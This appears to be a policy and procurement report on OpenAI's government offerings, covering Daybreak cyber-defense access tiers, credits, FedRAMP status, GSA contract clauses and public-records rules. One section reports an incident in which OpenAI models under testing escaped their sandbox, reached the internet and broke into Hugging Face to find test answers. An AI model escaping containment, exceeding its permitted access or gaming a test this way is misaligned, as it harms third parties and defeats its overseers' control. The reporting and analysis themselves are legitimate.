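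Some federal orders should eventually appear in USAspending, the government's public spending database. They will be hard to count, because an order placed through a reseller appears under the reseller's name and may include other products. The database doesn't cover what states, cities and tribes buy with their own money, so an outsider would have to look for those orders in thousands of budgets and contract records.

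## Cyber defense access: Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Daybreak is OpenAI's line of cybersecurity products and its program for approving who may use its models for sensitive security work. In September, OpenAI promised to approve every verified government entity for the program's lower level, Daybreak Blue, at half the standard price. Governments can also request the higher level, Daybreak Red, at full price.

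### What each level allows

The same request to find a weakness in a city's login page could come from the city's security team or from an attacker. OpenAI therefore blocks many security requests, including some legitimate ones. Software around the model screens each request, and the model is trained to refuse certain tasks.

Blue lifts the screening for approved defenders but leaves the model's own refusals in place, according to OpenAI's August 10 announcement of the two levels, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Red adds specialized models that OpenAI trained to refuse less often and to perform better at tasks such as finding unknown flaws.

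OpenAI compared the access levels on an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue makes almost no difference here because OpenAI reserves these tasks for Red. The announcement doesn't give a completion rate for the defensive requests that Blue is supposed to unblock, which would be more useful to a county deciding whether to apply.

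| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code, planning for likely threats | Sorting and ranking flaws, analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Testing systems by attacking them with permission, developing and validating exploits |
| Models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The Blue models, the Astra models, GPT-6.2 Sol and the specialized Cyber models |
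| Government price | Half of list price | Half of list price | Standard price |

Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol under the access rules in place in November 2026. A government with Blue can still use those models, but with the same safeguards as any other customer. Buyers could easily miss this because OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra and Blue in the same announcement. The company says it is working to extend the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

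The half-price offer for Blue may also add less than it seems. Blue is a setting on general-purpose models, and governments already pay half price for those models in ChatGPT and Codex. If OpenAI charges the ordinary token price for Blue requests, the separate discount makes no difference in those two products. It could matter for Blue requests through the API, since the published terms leave open whether the general discount applies to API use.

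Daybreak also includes a plugin for Codex. According to OpenAI, the plugin contains Daybreak Defense Factory, which scans code, investigates possible flaws and prepares patches for review, and Daybreak Red Team, which supports authorized security assessments. Daybreak Red Team is a tool, whereas Daybreak Red is an access level.

### Approval and permitted use

Governments have their own application route. OpenAI's September announcement does not define a "verified" government entity, and its general rules for Daybreak are less generous than the announcement's promise, since approval is not automatic and a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. OpenAI will probably grant Blue routinely to governments that prove their identity, while keeping the right to refuse. A county should still wait for approval before including Daybreak in its emergency plans.

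During the review, OpenAI may ask about the applicant's security capabilities, planned work and intended workspace. After OpenAI approves the workspace, an administrator must turn on Daybreak for chosen employees. In the Codex app, those employees must also turn on a Daybreak control before making a request. If they forget, the ordinary safeguards still apply, and they may think the approval has failed.

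Red requires stronger verification than Blue, and individuals cannot apply for it. Organizations with Red still need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model. OpenAI also checks that API requests to that model come from approved network addresses.

At both levels, staff may test only systems that their organization owns or has explicit permission to test. They may not share their access with outsiders. If a county manages computers for several small towns, its staff could probably test a town's system with the town's written permission, but they could not let the town's employees use the county's access. Counties in this position should settle the details with OpenAI first.

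OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, because people may misuse them and the models may act against their instructions. It monitors Daybreak use and requires legal attestations from users. It also urges customers to turn on auto-review, a Codex feature that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen and can block them. The company recommends running security work in an isolated environment, away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. Setting up such an environment is itself technical work.

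OpenAI promises governments "scaled training and enablement", meaning training for large numbers of staff and help getting started. Its announcement does not specify the courses' content or length.

### From a scan to a fix

Suppose a county's own programmers wrote its online permit system fifteen years ago and have since retired. Before a scan can start, someone has to find the current code, decide what the agent may read and get permission from whoever is responsible for the system. This could take longer than the scan.

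The agent then reads the code and lists possible flaws. Suppose it reports 60, including a page that might let one applicant see another's documents. Scanning takes little staff time, and a small government could do much of it with ordinary ChatGPT access, since OpenAI lists code review as a standard use.

The county now has to confirm which of the 60 are real. The agent can trace how the permit page checks a user's identity and write a test that shows whether the check works. It is less clear how far Blue users can go in proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that Blue does not support this step for newly discovered flaws, and OpenAI lists exploit validation under Red. But in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol developed exploits under Blue in a controlled environment, so Blue does not block all such work. The county could confirm many flaws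 with Blue and might need Red or an outside specialist for the rest.

To prioritize the confirmed flaws, the county needs information that is not in the code. The agent can estimate how serious a flaw is in general, but an employee knows that the permit system also holds contractors' bank details, or that the office will replace one module in January.

Next, the agent writes a patch and tests it. An engineer should review any important change, try it on a copy of the system, choose a time to install it and be ready to undo it. If the patch breaks the permit system on a Monday morning, the county has to deal with the builders waiting for permits.

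Many small governments don't have such an engineer. Organizations that run critical services have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Small towns also buy much of their software, and without the source code they have to report a flaw to the supplier and wait for a fix.

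A town could instead hire a security company to do the work. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, approved partners can build Blue or Red into managed services, in which the partner handles some or all of a customer's security. This solves part of the staffing problem, but the town would pay the partner's fees, and OpenAI has promised its half-price rate to governments, not to the companies that serve them. Someone in the town government would still have to approve changes to its systems.

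### One billion dollars, mostly in credits

On September 3, a week before the GSA announcement, OpenAI started a program for organizations with few security resources. OpenAI committed $1 billion to the program worldwide and said it would start in the United States, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The program gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, and the volunteers and organizations that maintain open-source software.

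OpenAI's announcement describes the $1 billion in two ways. It first says the money covers subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, but later calls it "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access", which OpenAI wants recipients to use within about six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers "$1 billion in Daybreak credits", and *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also calls the commitment credits. Most of the $1 billion is therefore probably access to OpenAI's products, though OpenAI did not break the total down. None of these descriptions mentions cash grants.

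A town can't use the credits to hire an engineer. If OpenAI counts them at list price, providing them costs the company less than $1 billion, because its token prices normally exceed the cost of computing. "Subsidized" does not necessarily mean free, so recipients may still have to pay part of the bill.

The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments. If OpenAI divided the whole amount equally among them, each would get about $11,000, enough for about 1,100 of the $10 coding tasks in the earlier price example. That would pay for a serious review of one town's code, but the program also has to serve utilities, banks and other countries.

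Governments have to apply for the credits separately from Blue. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, says that applying guarantees neither funding nor model access. A county should ask whether it can combine the credits with the half-price rate, and what it will pay once they run out. OpenAI's six-month target ends in early March 2027, almost two years before the GSA agreement ends.

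OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat information and helps public bodies respond to attacks. An initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders will get Daybreak, along with guided training and hands-on help checking flaws and coordinating repairs. This support is closer to what a small town needs than credits alone, but MS-ISAC serves thousands of organizations and OpenAI did not say how many would join the first group.

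OpenAI had already offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, plus Daybreak access and technical help, after attacks on American water systems. OpenAI says teams used the support to find and fix flaws while water service continued, but it did not name the utilities or say how many flaws they found.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's campaign for cyber defense followed a serious security failure of its own. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public, and did not yet know whose agent was responsible.

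Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that the attack had come from its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, and had reduced their usual refusals and switched off some safeguards. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which governments can use through Blue. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and which the company later identified in a technical report as the main driver of the attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. The incident is a good reason to follow the advice on isolation, even for a county reviewing its permit software, which is a much tamer task than OpenAI's test.

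OpenAI published the technical report on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded it had missed early signals that could have prompted a faster response. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organizations, published a 91-page analysis that day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The warnings had begun in May and June, so the analysis is little help in judging how OpenAI handled them.

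#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community. It wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

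OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions.

OpenAI does not dispute that its models broke into Hugging Face, and it has admitted that it missed warnings. California still has to prove that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, deceived the public or created a public nuisance. The admission helps the state's case, but it does not concede that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI said only that the signals looked important in hindsight. Problems at other labs would not settle whether OpenAI was careless, because those labs could have been careless too.

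### The argument for moving quickly

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the incident as a starting point for *The Defender's Window*, an essay published before the GSA agreement. *The Defender's Window* argues that AI will soon let ordinary attackers find weaknesses that organizations have ignored for years. Defenders can use the same abilities to find them first. OpenAI had tried to give defenders a lead by releasing its cyber capabilities only to people it trusted, but Brockman writes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind. The essay's title refers to the time left before attackers catch up.

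Brockman expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run because AI can write more secure code and mathematically prove that some software is safe. The urgent problem is the old software already in use.

The essay recommends ten steps. Brockman wants organizations to give their security team an agent immediately, start with the most exposed systems and work through known flaws. The agent should help write fixes, but people should review important changes. For sorting security alerts, Brockman suggests starting with an agent that can read records but not change them, with a human making every decision. Another step is to apply for Daybreak before an attack so that the team can practice investigating one.

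In one example of what an agent can do, ChatGPT found 13 issues on Brockman's personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour, although Brockman thought many were probably not exploitable on their own. A small town's website might benefit in the same way. But Brockman used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, so the example is better evidence of what ordinary ChatGPT can do than of what Daybreak can do.

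In late August, OpenAI and more than 150 organizations made a similar case in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They asked every organization to make security an immediate priority and to use cheaper models for broad coverage, saving the most capable ones for the hardest problems. They asked governments to fund defenses for essential services, expand trusted access programs and help hospitals, water utilities and local governments get AI tools. They asked AI companies to provide funding, training and hands-on support.

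OpenAI would benefit if governments accepted this argument, since Daybreak is one of the trusted access programs they might expand. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Brockman also tells readers to consider competitors' products. British security officials, who have no product to sell, largely agree about the danger, though one is much less confident about the defenders' advantage.

### Evidence that the models help defenders

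The clearest confirmed result comes from Chrome, Google's web browser. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the programming language of most interactive web pages. Using both flaws, they got past one of Chrome's internal barriers. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, which fixed one of them, a high-severity flaw. OpenAI also says the model found three critical flaws in a popular database and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. As of August, OpenAI had not named either product because it was still working on getting the flaws fixed.

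These findings show that experts using a strong model can find serious flaws in well-studied software, but not how long the work took, how many false alarms the researchers discarded or what they would have found without the model.

Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack is closer to a security team's ordinary work. The company used AI to pick out the attack from its routine daily security alerts. AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what the attacker did, which credentials it touched and which activity was a decoy. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. This is the company's own estimate from a single case, but it had little reason to promote another company's product while responding to an attack.

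Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model not made by OpenAI, and ran it on its own computers. Blue could prevent that kind of refusal, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to the program. But Hugging Face also valued keeping the attack data and stolen credentials on its own computers. It advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident, which would be easier for a large state than for a small town.

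The specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, doesn't always beat GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's benchmarks. It did better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that also rewarded detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI says this is because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. On a harder exploit test limited to 300 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue performed best and used tokens more efficiently. A government that pays half price for Blue and full price for Red should therefore try Blue first, even for some difficult work.

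OpenAI also quotes Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, an early customer. He said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved after weeks of intermittent effort. That is a large gain, but OpenAI chose which customer to quote, and SpecterOps employs specialists in attacking networks.

These results give a state with experienced security staff good reason to try the models, though none of them compares a government security team that has Daybreak with a similar team that lacks it. The evidence is much weaker for a town with one IT employee, whose main problem may not be finding flaws.

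### The autumn warnings

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an article on the cybersecurity news site The Record, reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. It also reported that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expected AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

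On November 3 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of newly discovered flaws.

Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were pairing automated hacking software, built to test defenses, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The two November statements are compatible because the NCSC said attackers were using known weaknesses, not newly discovered ones. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In early December the agency followed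 with a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The FBI warned on December 5 that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations worldwide, including government and law enforcement, but it did not name the victims or the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations.

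The NCSC's finding about familiar weaknesses is mildly encouraging for small governments, because installing updates, closing old accounts and requiring a second proof of identity at login would stop many attacks without Daybreak. An agent can help a town find what it has neglected, but a town that already knows its server is two years out of date should update it first.

### Objections and OpenAI's replies

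Wider access to these skills could help attackers, because a model that finds a flaw for a county can find the same flaw for a criminal. OpenAI's main reply is that attackers will get these skills anyway and defenders need them first. The NCSC's reports support part of this argument, since attackers already use open models that OpenAI doesn't control. So does Hugging Face's experience as the victim of an attack, when safeguards on commercial models delayed its investigation.

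This reply works better for Blue than for Red. Blue helps with tasks such as analyzing malware but still blocks most advanced attack requests, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them in OpenAI's test. If GPT-5.6-Cyber is better than anything attackers can download, leaked access would give them new capabilities. This is presumably why OpenAI requires stronger verification for Red and did not promise it to every government.

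Attackers could also steal an approved account. They already want access to commercial models, as the trade in illegally resold access shows, and a town that needs help with security may not protect its Daybreak login well. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login. Organizations follow separate rules, so a government should check whether OpenAI requires keys for its employees and, if not, require them itself. It can also reduce the number of accounts at risk by limiting Daybreak to the few people who need it.

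The most practical objection is that AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them. Horne said the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. Someone still has to install those patches on the machines that run Linux. If Daybreak gives the county in the earlier example 60 possible flaws and its only programmer can fix two a week, clearing the list will take 30 weeks.

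OpenAI agrees that finding flaws is not enough. Brockman writes that the company does not want to give people more findings to check, and Defense Factory prepares tested fixes along with its reports. These fixes should reduce the programmer's work on each flaw. They help less with software that the county bought from a supplier, or with a water system that operators can't take offline to install a patch. In those cases, the signatories of the open letter recommend other protections, which could include disconnecting a vulnerable machine from the internet.

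The signatories also want security companies to measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. OpenAI's published figures for Daybreak so far are mostly counts of flaws found and benchmark scores. It has also reported approving 2,000 organizations and workspaces by September.

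## Data protection, security authorization and contract terms

Governments that use ChatGPT for security work or routine letters send OpenAI information about their residents and operations. How OpenAI handles that information depends on their version of ChatGPT, their contract and the settings their administrators choose.

### Where a prompt goes

Suppose a caseworker pastes a resident's complaint into ChatGPT and asks for a draft reply. ChatGPT sends the complaint to servers that OpenAI manages, where a model generates the reply. OpenAI keeps the conversation in the agency's workspace so that the caseworker can return to it.

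OpenAI may store an agency's data in one country and process it in another. Its help page for organizations, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, distinguishes data residency (where OpenAI stores data) from inference residency (where a model processes it). Under the 2025 agreement, Carahsoft advertised "U.S.-only data residency", which would cover only storage. Neither GSA nor OpenAI repeated that promise in September 2026, so an agency that needs its data to stay in the United States should have its order require both storage and processing there.

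The caseworker's employer can probably see the conversation, because OpenAI offers a Compliance API that lets an organization export records from its workspace. Staff should not treat their chats as private. Some outside companies may also have access. GSA's contract terms let those that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance access government data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

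The agency's retention policy determines how long OpenAI keeps each chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, federal security rules do not require every agency to delete chats after 30 days, and archiving a chat does not change how long it is kept.

### The promise not to train on government data

OpenAI promised in September not to use ChatGPT Enterprise business data, including inputs and outputs, to train or improve its models. It made the same promise to federal agencies a year earlier, in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce*. If OpenAI keeps this promise, it won't train a future model on the resident's complaint, so that model can't repeat the complaint to a stranger.

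The promise does not stop OpenAI from storing the complaint or checking requests for misuse. It applies to ChatGPT Enterprise, so a caseworker who pastes the same complaint into a personal account loses the protection. An agency that connects ChatGPT to another company's service has to check what that company does with the data.

A buyer can negotiate broader wording than OpenAI's September promise, which refers only to "OpenAI models". In its contract with California State University, OpenAI (2026) agreed not to use the university's content to train its own models or anyone else's. The contract lists audio, video, screen sharing and attachments as well as text.

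### What FedRAMP authorization covers

FedRAMP has three main levels, based on the harm a breach could cause. Low is for systems where a breach would do limited damage, for example by leaking draft web pages. Moderate is for systems where a breach could seriously harm people, for example by exposing their benefit files. High is for systems where a failure could be catastrophic, such as some used in law enforcement and emergency services.

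OpenAI (2026) announced FedRAMP Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API on April 27, more than eight months after the $1 offer opened. The company obtained the authorization through FedRAMP 20x, a newer route that relies more on automated evidence.

The name "ChatGPT Enterprise" is slightly misleading because the FedRAMP authorization covers separate government versions. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the ordinary product under private-sector security audits and the FedRAMP versions in a separate table. A federal buyer should therefore check that the quote is for the FedRAMP version.

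| Version | Security status | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 audits; no FedRAMP level listed | The full commercial product |
| ChatGPT FedRAMP | FedRAMP Low and Moderate | Chat in a browser; Chat, Work and Codex in the desktop app |
| OpenAI API FedRAMP | FedRAMP Low and Moderate | The flagship GPT models and Daybreak models in the commercial API, but no image or speech models |
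| ChatGPT Gov | Depends on the agency's own Microsoft Azure environment | A version the agency installs and manages itself |

OpenAI lists no product at FedRAMP High and recommends the FedRAMP Moderate versions for civilian work with an agency's internal data. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* describes the self-hosted version for stricter requirements, including FedRAMP High and the FBI's rules on criminal justice information. That version runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, so the half-price offer may not apply to it.

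#### Later arrival of models and features

New models can reach the FedRAMP version later than the commercial one. Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) that GPT-5.6 was available to government users by August 4. In late November, OpenAI's help page listed every flagship model in the commercial API as also available in the FedRAMP API, though OpenAI still warned there that future releases might arrive at different times.

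The gap in features is larger but closing. In October, OpenAI described Work mode as "coming soon" and was still introducing the desktop app to some FedRAMP customers. Six weeks later, the app included Work and Codex. The browser version still has only Chat, so employees who cannot install the app also cannot use models that OpenAI reserves for Work and Codex, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Web search in the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT uses pages OpenAI has already saved. An employee who asks about a regulation revised yesterday may get an answer based on the old version. OpenAI advises finding the current text separately and uploading it.

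Agencies that began with the ordinary version may be able to make a one-time move to a new FedRAMP workspace. Conversations can move with them, but uploaded files and documents that ChatGPT produced do not. Links to the missing files may still appear in old conversations, so the loss is easy to overlook. Agencies have to download these files while they still have access, especially any they are legally required to keep.

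FedRAMP assesses how well a provider protects a cloud service, not how a model behaves when given tools and a difficult goal. GPT-5.6 became available for government work about two weeks after OpenAI admitted that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The authorization is good evidence about the security of the caseworker's stored chats, but weak evidence about what an agent might do with access to the agency's systems.

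### GSA's AI terms

GSA did not specify which document it meant by the "AI terms and conditions" in the agreement. It almost certainly meant contract clause 552.239-7001, since the first draft of that clause had nearly the same title. GSA was still revising the clause when it announced the OpenAI agreement.

#### The first draft

On March 6, 2026, GSA published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for sellers on the Multiple Award Schedule. The draft applied to contracts for AI capabilities and defined "American AI Systems". Contractors would have had to disclose any AI they used to carry out a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The clause would also have overridden a seller's commercial terms on AI, even where the government had already accepted them, as the law firm Crowell &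 Moring explained in *AI for Government* (2026).

Companies objected strongly, and they initially had only two weeks to comment. GSA delayed the rollout and extended the deadline to April 3.

#### The June revision and the listening session

On June 17, GSA published a version of its proposed AI contract clause limited to large language models. It would give contractors a chance to fix a violation before GSA ended a contract for cause, and would protect their trade secrets and material they already owned, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The government would own its data and any custom developments, and contractors could not use that data for training or commercial purposes, according to a summary by the contracting publication PubK.

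At a GSA listening session on July 14, contracting experts and AI companies called the draft too vague. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement specialist at George Washington University, suggested deciding which information needs protection by asking whether it comes from the government's use of AI, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could work this out from many records even if no single record reveals it.

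The third question addresses a real problem. If 40 employees of a bank regulator start asking ChatGPT about the same small bank, each question may be harmless, but together they suggest an investigation. OpenAI's promise about training on inputs and outputs does not clearly cover that pattern.

Contractors thought the June draft was better but still needed work, as Robles reported in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the protection of companies' intellectual property but wanted a clearer scope and a phased introduction (PSC, 2026). It also argued that developers of open-weight models could not realistically meet duties passed down from a contractor they might never deal with. Palantir, a data analysis company, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

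GSA argued that the clause would protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly and with confidence, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A standard clause can do both if it spares agencies from negotiating the same protections separately. The alternative is often the supplier's own contract. Under a 2025 version of its standard business agreement, OpenAI treated customers as having accepted the terms once they used the service.

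#### The final clause

GSA issued the final text on September 28 as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it in new contracts from October 19, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has not given dates.

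The final clause adopts a test close to Tillipman's. It defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or allows inferences about its nonpublic activities. That would cover the bank regulator's 40 questions. Will does not mention any weakening of government data ownership or the training ban among the final changes, so both rules probably remain.

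The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms that an employee accepts by clicking a button, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 13 alert from the law firm Wiley. It also gives contractors several duties:

- They must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours.
- They have seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes answers less accurate.
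- They must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. The model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The government may test the model and suspend its use at any time. If it ends an order because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor is liable for the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25% of the order's value. The limit would be $72,000 on the $288,000 order in the earlier price example. An agency that has built its own software around ChatGPT could easily spend more than that on replacing it.

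When an agency buys through a reseller, the reseller is the main contractor and OpenAI, which handles the data, counts as a subcontractor. The reseller has to pass the relevant duties on to OpenAI and document that it has done so. The agency might therefore hear about a breach through the reseller, which does not run the service, so it would be sensible to agree on a direct contact at OpenAI beforehand.

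#### Which version applies

GSA announced the OpenAI agreement 18 days before it issued the final clause, and the agreement took effect before the clause became mandatory. GSA lets contracting officers decide whether to update existing contracts. It planned to add the clause to Multiple Award Schedule contracts in an update scheduled for November 6.

The final clause therefore probably governs new orders if the seller's contract includes the update. An order from early October could fall under the June wording or under terms that GSA negotiated separately with OpenAI, and the published documents do not show which applies. A buyer can check its own order by asking the seller for the clause's number, date and full text.

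#### Remaining objections

Most of the critics quoted in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) preferred the final clause to the drafts. The title quotes Tillipman's reaction to GSA's removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles". A July 2025 executive order allows agencies to buy only AI models that follow these principles, a requirement Tillipman considers unworkable both technically and in contracts. Contractors must still provide related documents on request.

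The main dispute is now over the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. She worried that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, also saw some room for political pressure, but less than in the earlier drafts.

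This concern matters to agencies as well as to OpenAI, because an official who can suspend a model at any time could interrupt an office's work over a dispute unrelated to how well ChatGPT protects data or drafts letters.

### Federal rules on using and buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, issued two memoranda in April 2025 that cover which tasks ChatGPT may do, a question that a signed contract does not settle. M-25-21 is about using AI, and M-25-22 is about buying it.

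Under M-25-21, agencies appoint a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of their AI uses each year and set a policy on generative AI. The strictest rules apply to high-impact uses, where an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Before such a use begins, the agency must test the system and assess its likely effects. Once the use begins, it must monitor the results, train the staff who rely on them, keep a person accountable and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply with these rules. Agencies must stop a high-impact use that does not comply, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

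If a caseworker has already denied a claim and asks ChatGPT to make the letter clearer, that is probably not a high-impact use. It almost certainly becomes one if ChatGPT reads the file and recommends a denial, and caseworkers usually follow its recommendations. Staff can do both tasks in the same account, and neither the price nor the FedRAMP authorization distinguishes between them. The free license makes it easy for an office to move gradually from the first task to the second, so managers need to tell staff which uses are high-impact.

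M-25-22 requires contracts to bar suppliers from using an agency's nonpublic data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent, so a promise on OpenAI's website is not enough. Agencies must also protect their ability to take their data elsewhere, and they must arrange to test and monitor what they buy. If they expect a high-impact use, they should tell bidders before the award.

### What states, cities and tribes must settle themselves

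The OMB memoranda do not bind state, local or tribal governments. It is also unclear how far GSA's clause protects their data, because GSA wrote it for federal purchases. A county that orders under the agreement should ask for the same data protections in its own order, with the county named as the owner of the data.

State rules may determine which version of ChatGPT a state or local government can buy. Texas has its own security certification for cloud services, TX-RAMP, and both of OpenAI's FedRAMP versions are certified at Level 2. A police department must meet the FBI's rules before putting criminal records into ChatGPT, even if other city departments can use the ordinary version.

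The California State University contract is a useful model for other terms too. It makes OpenAI responsible for its subcontractors' work. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must notify the university, which may then end the contract.

#### Requests for chat logs

Public-records laws generally cover documents about government business, whatever software produced them, so a resident or reporter may be able to obtain an employee's conversations with ChatGPT. In 2025, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used records requests to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the Washington State cities of Everett and Bellingham. In the logs, officials used ChatGPT for work that included policy documents and emails to residents.

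A county should set its retention policy before it opens accounts. Suppose a resident asks for every chat about a rezoning decision made last spring. If the county deletes chats after 30 days, it may have nothing to hand over and may have broken state record-keeping rules. If it keeps everything, staff may have to search thousands of conversations and remove private information about other residents. The right period depends on state law and the kind of record, so the county's records officer and lawyer should choose it.

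The county also needs to know how to retrieve the chats. It could make a trial export through OpenAI's compliance tools, search it for one topic and check whether attachments are included. The law may also treat conversations in personal accounts as public records, but these are harder to recover because the county does not control the accounts. Because the licenses are free, a government has little reason to leave employees on personal accounts.

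## What use in government has shown so far

The 2026 agreement is two months old, so most evidence on how ChatGPT helps governments comes from earlier contracts and pilots, often with older models.

### Access and active use

By May 2026, federal agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, according to GSA's Birgit Smeltzer. She estimated that these orders had made AI available to about 3.4 million people, FedScoop reported. The estimate covers every AI supplier in the program, including Google and Anthropic. It is close to the number of federal civilian employees and active-duty troops combined, so GSA probably counted everyone at each agency that ordered, whether or not they had opened an account.

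In August, an OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over 1 million users in federal, state and local government. In September, OpenAI instead reported more than 1 million employees with access, which is the safer description. Even regular use would be weak evidence that ChatGPT helps, since an employee can open it every day and get answers no better than a web search would have given.

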